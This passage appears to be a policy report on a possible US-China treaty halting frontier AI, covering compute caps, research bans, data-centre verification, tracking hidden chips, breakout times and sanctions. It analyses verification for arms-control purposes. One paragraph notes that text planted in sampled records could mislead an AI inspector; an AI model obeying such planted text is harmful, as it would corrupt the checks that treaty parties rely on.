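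A sudden advance could upset the schedule. The authors cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. A limit on training also doesn't cover the gains that reasoning systems make by using more compute when they run. They accept that their draft depends on developers still needing large amounts of compute to improve their models.

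The parties could change the limits during negotiations or after signing. Leaving these decisions to a small council is meant to speed up changes, but if each member had a veto, either government could block a reduction that its companies disliked. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the limits automatically every year unless both governments agreed to keep them unchanged. The governments could still dispute the size of the reduction, because estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely. Inspectors could settle some disputes by testing the best models that members had trained just below the limit.

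The limits could also rise. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting them once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They would also want strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a globally monitored project to continue development carefully.

### Limits on research

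Because better methods undermine a cap, the draft restricts research into them. Members would ban work that brings ASI closer or makes the treaty harder to check, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Developers with permission for a medium-sized training run could use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research.

If the research ban cut the yearly gain in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cluster limit would stay above one chip for almost seven years. But research is harder to observe than training, since a new idea needs only a few people and perhaps a few chips. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and they cite existing restrictions on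 nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

A broad ban could also prolong the halt. The treaty would stay in force until alignment research had succeeded, but that research often requires experiments with capable models. Sheehan's warning that testing for a capability can be hard to distinguish from building it applies here too. Officials would have to judge thousands of projects, and cautious officials would probably refuse the doubtful ones.

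A government that rejected research limits could still sign a compute cap, but it should expect to gain a year or two from the cap rather than decades.

### What third states would have to do

Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached today's frontier. According to United Nations figures quoted by Tanner and colleagues, all other countries together have about a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. That is more than enough for a prohibited training run, which 10,000 chips could complete in three days.

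The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership. Each member would apply the same training limits, help locate the chips on its territory, allow its large clusters to be monitored and restrict the same research. In return, it could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused to join would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions later. If a state tried to build ASI anyway, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

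Many governments would find these terms unattractive. In consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That summer, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories. These governments joined to get more AI, so a coalition that wanted to limit AI would have to offer them a lot of access to it.

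They would also have little say. The Executive Council could admit states with special leverage over AI, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, has more than most. But China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a member state.

### Objections to a halt

The draft would give governments the power to centralise data centres, monitor training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse this power. They reply that without a treaty, a private company would probably build ASI, and one to ten people might then control the world's most powerful technology. This is a good answer for anyone who expects ASI soon and thinks somebody could control it. If ASI is decades away, people would live under the extra surveillance for little benefit. The safeguards Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow legal powers and transparency,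 would also offer less protection in China, where courts and journalists have little power over the state.

A halt would also deprive people of whatever better general models might have done for medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with the costs to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts consider about right, justifies these losses. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 might reasonably prefer a higher cap or a secure-system agreement.

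Another alternative is to build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop. Even where defences eventually work, attackers may have the better tools for a while. Events in 2026 partly support this argument, since the defenders' head start with Mythos Preview was probably too short for many users to receive fixes before GLM-5.3 came out.

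The most immediate obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and both governments' statements since then suggest that this hasn't changed. A halt has some support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI, according to VOA. Trump's position makes American agreement to a pause or a ban very unlikely while he is president.

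For this reason the draft includes a plan to build up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could come first. But Asia Society expects even a loose combination of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years. If AI methods keep improving threefold a year, a compute cap signed two years from now will have to be one-ninth of a cap signed today to have the same effect.

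## Checking declared data centres without exposing their secrets

A compute cap or a secure-system agreement would require each government to let its rival check what happens inside its data centres. States have often refused that kind of access, even when a deal would have spared both sides an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the state being inspected.

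### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman describe a bargain between a state that can arm in secret and another that can watch it and respond by arming too or by attacking. A deal has to give the watching state a good enough chance of catching a violation without giving it so much other information that it gains a large military advantage.

Their formula for the chance of catching a violation weighs what a cheat could lose against what it could gain. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

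[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheating state gains from new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5, and the left side reaches 5 when τ is about 44%. If satellites and spies would detect only 20% of attempts, the two states can't make a deal without inspectors. Inspectors who raised the detection rate to 60% would make cheating unprofitable. But if the inspectors also learned where the inspected state was weak, its rival might do better by attacking than by keeping its promise.

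In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

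Limits on AI are hard to verify because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can learn little about a rival's computations without the rival's cooperation. But an inspector with free access could copy a model's weights and take them home. The inspector could also read customers' requests, which contain business and personal secrets, and a military's requests, which might reveal its plans.

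Researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads, whose radiation can show that a warhead is genuine but can also reveal its design. They developed "information barriers", sealed measuring systems that take a detailed reading and display only an agreed result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes one such system, CIVET, which analyses the reading with jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware that performs a single comparison.

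According to Cankaya's draft, three decades of research on nuclear verification produced no electronic system that both sides trusted and that was more complex than a very minimal chip. Checking a data centre takes far more computing than checking a warhead, so the newer proposals try to avoid needing a complex machine that both sides must trust.

### One check from start to finish

Cankaya and Harack and colleagues propose similar schemes. Suppose the United States and China have agreed that large data centres may run only models on an approved list, and the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre with 100,000 chips. China, whose compliance is being checked, is the prover, and the United States is the verifier. They swap roles when China checks a data centre in Texas.

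Inspectors begin by counting the chips and comparing the total with China's declaration. The count sets an upper limit on how much computing the site can do. The inspectors also trace every cable that leaves the building and install cameras to make sure nobody adds new cables. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the tamper-proof cameras used in nuclear safeguards are not commercially available, so inspectors would probably start with ordinary security cameras.

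Next, the two sides install network taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. These devices copy all the traffic passing through a cable, including customers' requests, the answers sent back, and any models or files that staff transfer in or out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the taps there because a secret computation is of little use if its results can't leave the building. China could still run a prohibited model, but would find it hard to benefit from it.

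The taps send the United States only a cryptographic commitment to each batch of traffic. This is a short string of characters computed from the traffic record by a mathematical function called a hash. The same record always produces the same string, a one-letter change produces a completely different one, and nobody can practically work out the record from the string. The tap digitally signs each string to show which device produced it. China keeps the records, but it can't alter one later without the United States noticing that it no longer matches its string.

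China also needs to know that the taps send nothing except fingerprints. An optical splitter on the outgoing cable gives China a copy of everything the United States receives, which China can compare with fingerprints it calculates from its own records. A simple splitter is made of fused glass fibres and has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.

Some time later, the United States picks some of the fingerprints at random and asks for the records behind them. China committed to its records before it knew which ones the United States would choose, so it can't correct only those. The countries can negotiate the length of the delay as part of the agreement, as Harack and colleagues point out. A government might accept a check on military work several months later, once the plans involved were out of date.

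China then feeds the chosen records, the model's weights and its settings into a separate group of computers. Harack and colleagues would put these computers in a neutral data centre that both countries build, inspect and guard. Cankaya would put them inside the prover's site, cut off from every other network, so that the secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. This reassures the prover more, but it requires a heavily guarded room at every monitored site.

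The computers repeat the original work. To check a record that an approved model answered a request, for example, they run that model on the same request and compare the new answer with the original. A match shows the record is true. The computers then check whether the work was allowed, which in this example only means looking up the model on the list.

In Cankaya's version, at least three sets of computers make every check: one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one from a third party. No result leaves the room unless they all agree. Both governments then receive a yes if the whole sample complied, or a no with the fingerprints of the records that didn't. A fast chip that nobody fully trusts can still do the heavy calculation, as long as it doesn't have access to the answer China claimed, which it would need to fake a match. A much simpler trusted device then compares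 the two answers.

If China can't produce a record that matches its fingerprint, it fails the check. But if the re-run gives a different answer, the record may be false or the equipment may be faulty. The two governments would need a procedure for finding out which, and Cankaya's draft leaves most of it undecided.

### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the data centre does itself, so the scheme relies on sampling. If a share *p* of the records hides a violation and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

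P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records hide a violation, a single check has a 99% chance of missing. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the verifier has a 95.1% chance of finding at least one violation. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

| Share of records hiding a violation | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
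|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, inspectors need 3 / p checks for a 95% chance of detecting a violation that used a share p of a data centre's computing, provided that they choose records in proportion to the computing behind them. The share they need to detect depends on the size of the data centre. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. One per cent of that is roughly three times what DeepSeek needed to train R1. A single training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, would use only 0.08% of the site's yearly computing. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 3,800 checks a year, or ten a day.

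Rare misuse is much harder to catch. If someone at the site put ten questions about a pathogen to an approved model in a year with a billion requests, 3,800 random checks would have about one chance in 26,000 of finding any of them. Sampling therefore works for enforcing limits on large-scale training and use, but to prevent a few dangerous requests, a developer has to screen every request as it arrives.

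Even a small number of checks can deter a state that would have to cheat for a long time. With 100 checks a month, a state that hides violations in 1% of its records has a 37% chance of going undetected for the first month, but only a 5% chance of going undetected for three months. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

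### What the calculation takes for granted

The 95% figure assumes that the records are complete. If a cable bypasses the taps, its traffic is missing from the records that inspectors sample, so more checks will not find it. Checks on monitored chips also cannot rule out work in secret data centres, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out; finding those takes other methods. Cankaya and colleagues require guards or sensors that would detect any hidden connection, but leave the design of that security to others.

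The prover also has to answer every challenge. If a missing record had no consequences, China could simply lose the incriminating ones.

Finally, each check must identify a violation when it examines one. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting a 1% violation, and the verifier needs 600 checks to get back to 95%. A computer can easily look up whether a model is on a list, but it can't easily determine what a computation is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that users might disguise prohibited work so that a program that sorts workloads classifies it as permitted.

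An AI system could read the sampled records inside the sealed room and report only a verdict. Cankaya mentions a design in which the AI can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This would protect the prover's secrets, but the AI could still misjudge a record, and someone could plant text in the records to mislead it.

False alarms may be the most serious weakness. If one check in a thousand wrongly reported a violation, the 3,800 checks a year at the example site would produce about four false alarms. If China hid a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP there, the same checks would produce about three true alarms, so the United States could hardly tell from the number of alarms whether China had cheated that year. One critic of Cankaya's draft argues that a cheat could exploit this by staying within the normal level of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

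The objection is strongest where an AI inspector has to make a judgment, and weaker where the rule is simple and an exact re-run can settle the matter. Cankaya proposes that the parties measure typical errors in tests before relying on the system, then agree on stages of investigation, with the prover disclosing more at each stage. A limit on unexplained failures would also help the prover, because the verifier's equipment could leak a little information through deliberate failures.

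### Results that do not repeat exactly

Re-running works best if the same calculation always gives the same answer. But AI chips round numbers, so a total can depend slightly on the order in which they add them. A tiny difference can change one word of a model's answer, and then every word after it. If the verifier tolerates small mismatches, the prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak in their design. In the worst case, the prover could smuggle a large model out of a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips in less than three days.

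The remedy is to record enough about the original computation to repeat it exactly, including the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together. DeepSeek has published software that makes its V4 model's results repeat exactly, reportedly with little loss of speed, which suggests that a leading Chinese developer could meet the requirement without much sacrifice. The critic who raised the problem of false alarms had also expected exact re-running to be a nightmare for the industry. After a reply from Cankaya, the critic withdrew this objection for running finished models but not for training them.

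Another reason training is harder to check is that the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another during a run but very little with the outside world. Taps at the edge of the building record the training data going in and perhaps the finished model coming out, but miss almost everything in between. Cankaya would start by checking the use of models and rely on audits of finished models until better methods exist.

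In one such method, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors choose an interval and repeat the training from the saved weights to see whether they arrive at the next copy. Ansari (2026), an engineering researcher at the University of Chester, judges in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, that this method still needs research. A developer might be able to produce a convincing series of copies without having done the training it claims. The checks are therefore more developed for a secure-system agreement, which governs how states run their models, than for a cap on training runs.

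Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. With one, China could convince the United States that an approved model had produced a certain record, without showing anyone the record or the weights. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove a single pass through a fairly small language model. At that speed, three chips could produce more than 300 proofs a day. For a model a hundred times larger, 300 proofs a day would take about 28 chips, if proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in that system's tests. But the proofs use whole numbers and don't yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so small mismatches would remain a problem too.

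### Building the checks into the hardware

Network taps leave the AI chips as they are. The alternative is to have the chips, or the boxes around them, produce the evidence.

Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", in which the chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data, hides the data from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program it ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Ansari reports that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over many chips, such as large training runs, though Nvidia had suggested that it would add this.

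A British institute and an American company can reasonably rely on an American chip, but rivals can't do so as easily. China might suspect hidden functions in an Nvidia chip, as the United States might in a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. A manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

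Chipmakers could also build in a meter that counts operations, which would be ideal for a compute cap. It would need little space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Time is a bigger obstacle. By one estimate in the survey, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. By then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen at least 400-fold if better methods cut it by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume.

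The FlexHEG proposal ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") would add a second processor to each AI chip and seal the two in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions would pass through this "guarantee processor", which would record them and could check them against agreed rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. Because the guarantee processor is separate, engineers can keep it simple and use published designs that both rivals can study. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers are confident some version will work but think strong physical security could take several years. How much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip is still unknown.

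A guarantee processor could also refuse to run work without a licence. It would then enforce an agreement as well as check it, and a state might find that it had given its rivals the power to shut down its data centres. The designers suggest requiring several governments to approve certain operations jointly. States that import their chips would still have good reason to resist, and Ansari expects that they will.

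A major state's best laboratories could probably open any enclosure. Ansari argues that an enclosure doesn't have to keep them out, because opening thousands of devices one by one is impractical, and inspectors only need tampering to leave detectable traces. Inspectors at nuclear sites also look for signs of tampering. A hidden flaw introduced during manufacture would be worse than tampering with individual devices, because it could affect every device at once.

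### Power meters and permanent inspectors

Simpler methods reveal less about the computing but could start sooner. A power meter measures how much electricity a data centre uses, and inspectors can compare this with what the declared work should need. Operators already have power meters, and the readings reveal few secrets. But Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors relying on power readings would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

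Meters are also imprecise. If the comparison left 5% of the work unexplained, a site with 100,000 chips could hide about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, far more than a strict cap would allow for a single training run. Meters are mainly useful for detecting secret training runs that the taps miss. A run whose results never leave the building still uses electricity, even though it doesn't show up in the outgoing traffic.

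Permanent inspectors could start work as soon as two governments agreed to admit them, and every other method needs people to check cables and seals. Inspectors can't see what a chip is computing, though, and they may also be spies, as Iraq feared. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where host-country representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

| Method | Readiness | What the prover exposes | Who must trust what |
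|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectors | Possible now | The site's layout and staff | The prover trusts the inspectors not to spy |
| Power meters | Possible now for rough checks | Total electricity use | Both trust the meters |
| Network taps and re-running | Designs and early tests | Fingerprints and agreed results | Each trusts its own computers and the simple optical parts |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but not proven against a hostile state | Agreed results | Both trust the chip's maker |
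| FlexHEG | Several years of research | Agreed results, perhaps control of the chips | Both trust the guarantee processor and its enclosure |
| New meters inside chips | About five to eight years | The number of operations | Both trust the chip's maker |

Network taps with re-running offer the best balance for the United States and China, because each can build its own checking devices. A state that makes no chips would have to buy the devices from one of them or from a third country. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so that state would at least have more suppliers than it does for AI chips.

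### How soon the checks could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect that rules for AI inside weapons would be only partly verifiable even then. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armed forces use AI for secret work. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years.

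Baker and colleagues are more cautious in a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review. They examine six "layers" of verification: features inside chips, network taps, power meters and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence work. They outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identify, but they expect that states could evade the technical layers until research progresses substantially. The strongest taps would record traffic between individual chips, which would require companies to redesign the surrounding hardware. If every chip needed its own device, manufacturers would have to produce and install millions of them.

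The two reports differ less than they appear to, because a first device at the edge of a building might take months, while a system that can withstand a hostile state would take years. Their agreement that such a system is possible is slightly weaker evidence than if they were fully independent, since Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist, contributed to both.

Most of the work in 2026 is on single components. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of their network device in a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that does a similar job at full speed, so the speed gap is probably a solvable engineering problem. The team had not yet built the device, and expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for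 several months.

Cankaya's draft also describes a program that exactly reproduced the results of a small language model. It reports early experiments at the company Amodo Design on filling a computer's memory with random data so that nothing undeclared can remain in it. Amodo is also investigating whether taps can read the very fast connections inside data centres. If they can, this would help most with training runs, where the present scheme is weakest.

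The two governments could test the taps and the sealed room before signing a compute cap. They could use one ordinary commercial data centre in each country, running open-weight models on invented customer requests. Each side's engineers could plant violations in the records and count how many the other side found and how often it raised a false alarm. A negotiator would need both numbers before relying on the scheme to enforce a limit.

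## Finding undeclared computing and responding in time

Checks inside a declared data centre can't detect a training run somewhere else, so a verifier also has to find undeclared chips early enough to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is where an agreement is most likely to fail.

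### Counting the chips

The search can start from production and sales records:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all of them, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. China would have to admit the inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could currently hide a factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

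*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites. New chips might eventually report their location. A chip would respond to signals from several servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Today's chips are not secure enough to stop a state from faking the responses.

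The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million would still be missing. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

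Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because their sales records are false or stop at a middleman. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Even a very good count could miss a dangerous number of chips. Ten thousand chips are 0.05% of 20.2 million, so a count that was 99.9% complete could miss twice that many. Scher and colleagues point out that growth in the world's total would not help, because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total.

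Sales records also don't show whether a declared data centre contains more chips than its owner admits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore recommends that inspectors look for undeclared items at declared sites, including in areas that supposedly contain no chips. It also suggests watching purchases of the equipment that data centres need.

### Looking for buildings and power

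Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch combines satellite images with building permits, company statements and news reports. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a verifier who noticed the construction early could have more than a year's warning.

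By December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the AI computing power in use, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily secret, since Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. But Epoch also used public permits and company announcements, which a secret project would not provide. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check on such documents.

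Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images but none of the four smaller ones. This is a single small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But if a state tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that it would go unnoticed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

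Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, use almost the same amount of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A steady load of 10 megawatts would therefore be a good reason to visit a site, but not to accuse its owner. A site with only a hundred chips would be harder to spot, because it would use about 100 kilowatts, as much as many medium-sized businesses. The verifier would also need the other state's electricity records, which that state could withhold or alter.

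### Asking the people who would know

A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think states could use whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work sooner than any other method, because these need no new technology.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 18% if only 20 do. The real chance would depend on how loyal the staff were and what they feared would happen to them. A state would choose them carefully, so a programme to encourage reporting would need confidential ways to report and a credible promise of protection, perhaps abroad.

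Interviews can reveal contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but they fail if everyone lies well. Intelligence agencies don't need the other state's permission to spy on it, but they often can't show their evidence to other governments without exposing a source, so an American accusation might convince only the US government.

Unrecorded chips weaken all of these methods. A state that already has them doesn't need purchases that inspectors could trace. It may also need little new construction and only a small staff, so satellites have less to detect and fewer people might reveal the work.

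### How quickly hidden chips could break a limit

Breakout time is the time a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach a prohibited capability. If that capability requires a training run of a known size, the minimum is

breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed used)

An H100-class chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Ten thousand chips would therefore need

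10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek's R1. The next table gives the times for other groups of chips. Its last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's results for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
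| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 290 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Unlikely |
| 100 | 100 kW | 290 days | 79 years | No |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | about 500 years | No |

An agreement that prohibits only very large training runs is much easier to enforce. The four proposals that set an absolute limit on training put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand hidden chips would take three days to reach the lowest limit and eight years to reach the highest. But a higher limit permits more capable models, which may already be dangerous.

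The table shows why the MIRI draft, with its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, allows no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. Suppose a verifier needs six months to discover a prohibited run and stop it. A group of up to about 160 chips could not finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, the safe number falls to 54 after one year and 18 after two. So for about two years after signing, a limit of 16 would give the verifier the six months it needs.

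Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their timetable for registering existing chips. Authorities would start monitoring groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and smaller groups over two years. By their calculation, each deadline is close to the time a group of that size would need for a prohibited run. They assume that chips run at full speed, so their times are shorter than those in the table (two years rather than five for 16 chips).

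A state could also link many small groups of chips. Joining 625 groups of 16 would give it 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days if the connections did not slow them down. Today the connections probably would slow them down considerably, but that could change, so Harack and colleagues would extend monitoring to small data centres.

### What makes breakout shorter or longer

The formula leaves out preparation. A state that doesn't know how to build the prohibited model would need many experiments first, and some of its large runs might fail. The formula is more accurate if the method is well known.

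Better methods shorten the time for everyone. With the same two-thirds cut in the computing needed each year, 10,000 chips could match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days if they started a year from now, in 32 days if they started in two years, and in 11 days if they started in three. An inspection system that is fast enough when the parties sign could be too slow a year or two later, even if nobody acquires another chip.

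A state that steals or downloads a model's weights can skip the training time altogether. Further training of a good model also takes much less compute than training one from scratch. The MIRI draft therefore sets a stricter limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, but 100 chips could reach it in 29 days. Protecting the leader's weights may do more to hold back a state far behind the frontier than searching for every small group of chips.

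A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Its rival would know immediately but might have very little time to respond, because a site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues' draft asks a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a state in a hurry could ignore the rule.

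They mention several stronger precautions. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or require licences from several governments to keep new chips running. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew from the agreement. These measures would work only on declared chips, and governments would probably resist them. If the parties instead dismantled their chips and factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

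### From suspicion to sanctions

To stop a violation, the other parties have to detect it, decide what to do and act before the breakout time is over:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose these steps take three months, one month and two months. If a training run needs 10²⁶ FLOP and uses 10,000 hidden chips, the parties would finish almost four months before the run does. After a year of improvements in training methods, they would finish almost three months too late. Discovering the chips during delivery or installation, before training began, would give them more time, which is another reason to track chips from the factory.

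A private question is the natural first step, because the suspicious load might belong to a cryptocurrency mine, or the accused government might not know what one of its companies was doing. But a guilty government could use the talks to delay, so the agreement should set a deadline for an answer.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier could demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place the other side has not declared. Inspectors would recognise a large data centre immediately. A government with no hidden data centre might still refuse because the building was a secret military site, and the verifier could not distinguish its refusal from that of a government hiding one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, or treat it as a sign of one, as nuclear inspectors do. That would discourage stalling, but it would also pressure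 governments to open sites that have nothing to do with AI.

Sanctions are slower because they take time to agree and their economic effects build up over months or years. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on with its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. A large economy such as China or the United States could hold out longer and hurt the countries that imposed the sanctions. The threat of sanctions may still deter a state that values trade more than the prohibited model.

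Cutting off a violator's chip supply would limit what it could do next, but would not stop a training run on chips it already has. The United States can restrict China's supply, but China can't do the same in return and would have to retaliate in some other area of trade. Washington has also already imposed much of what it could threaten, so the threat would deter China more if the agreement first relaxed the existing controls and gave Beijing something to lose.

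### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If sanctions are too slow, a state might try to disrupt the project itself. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang based a strategy on the threat of such disruption in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

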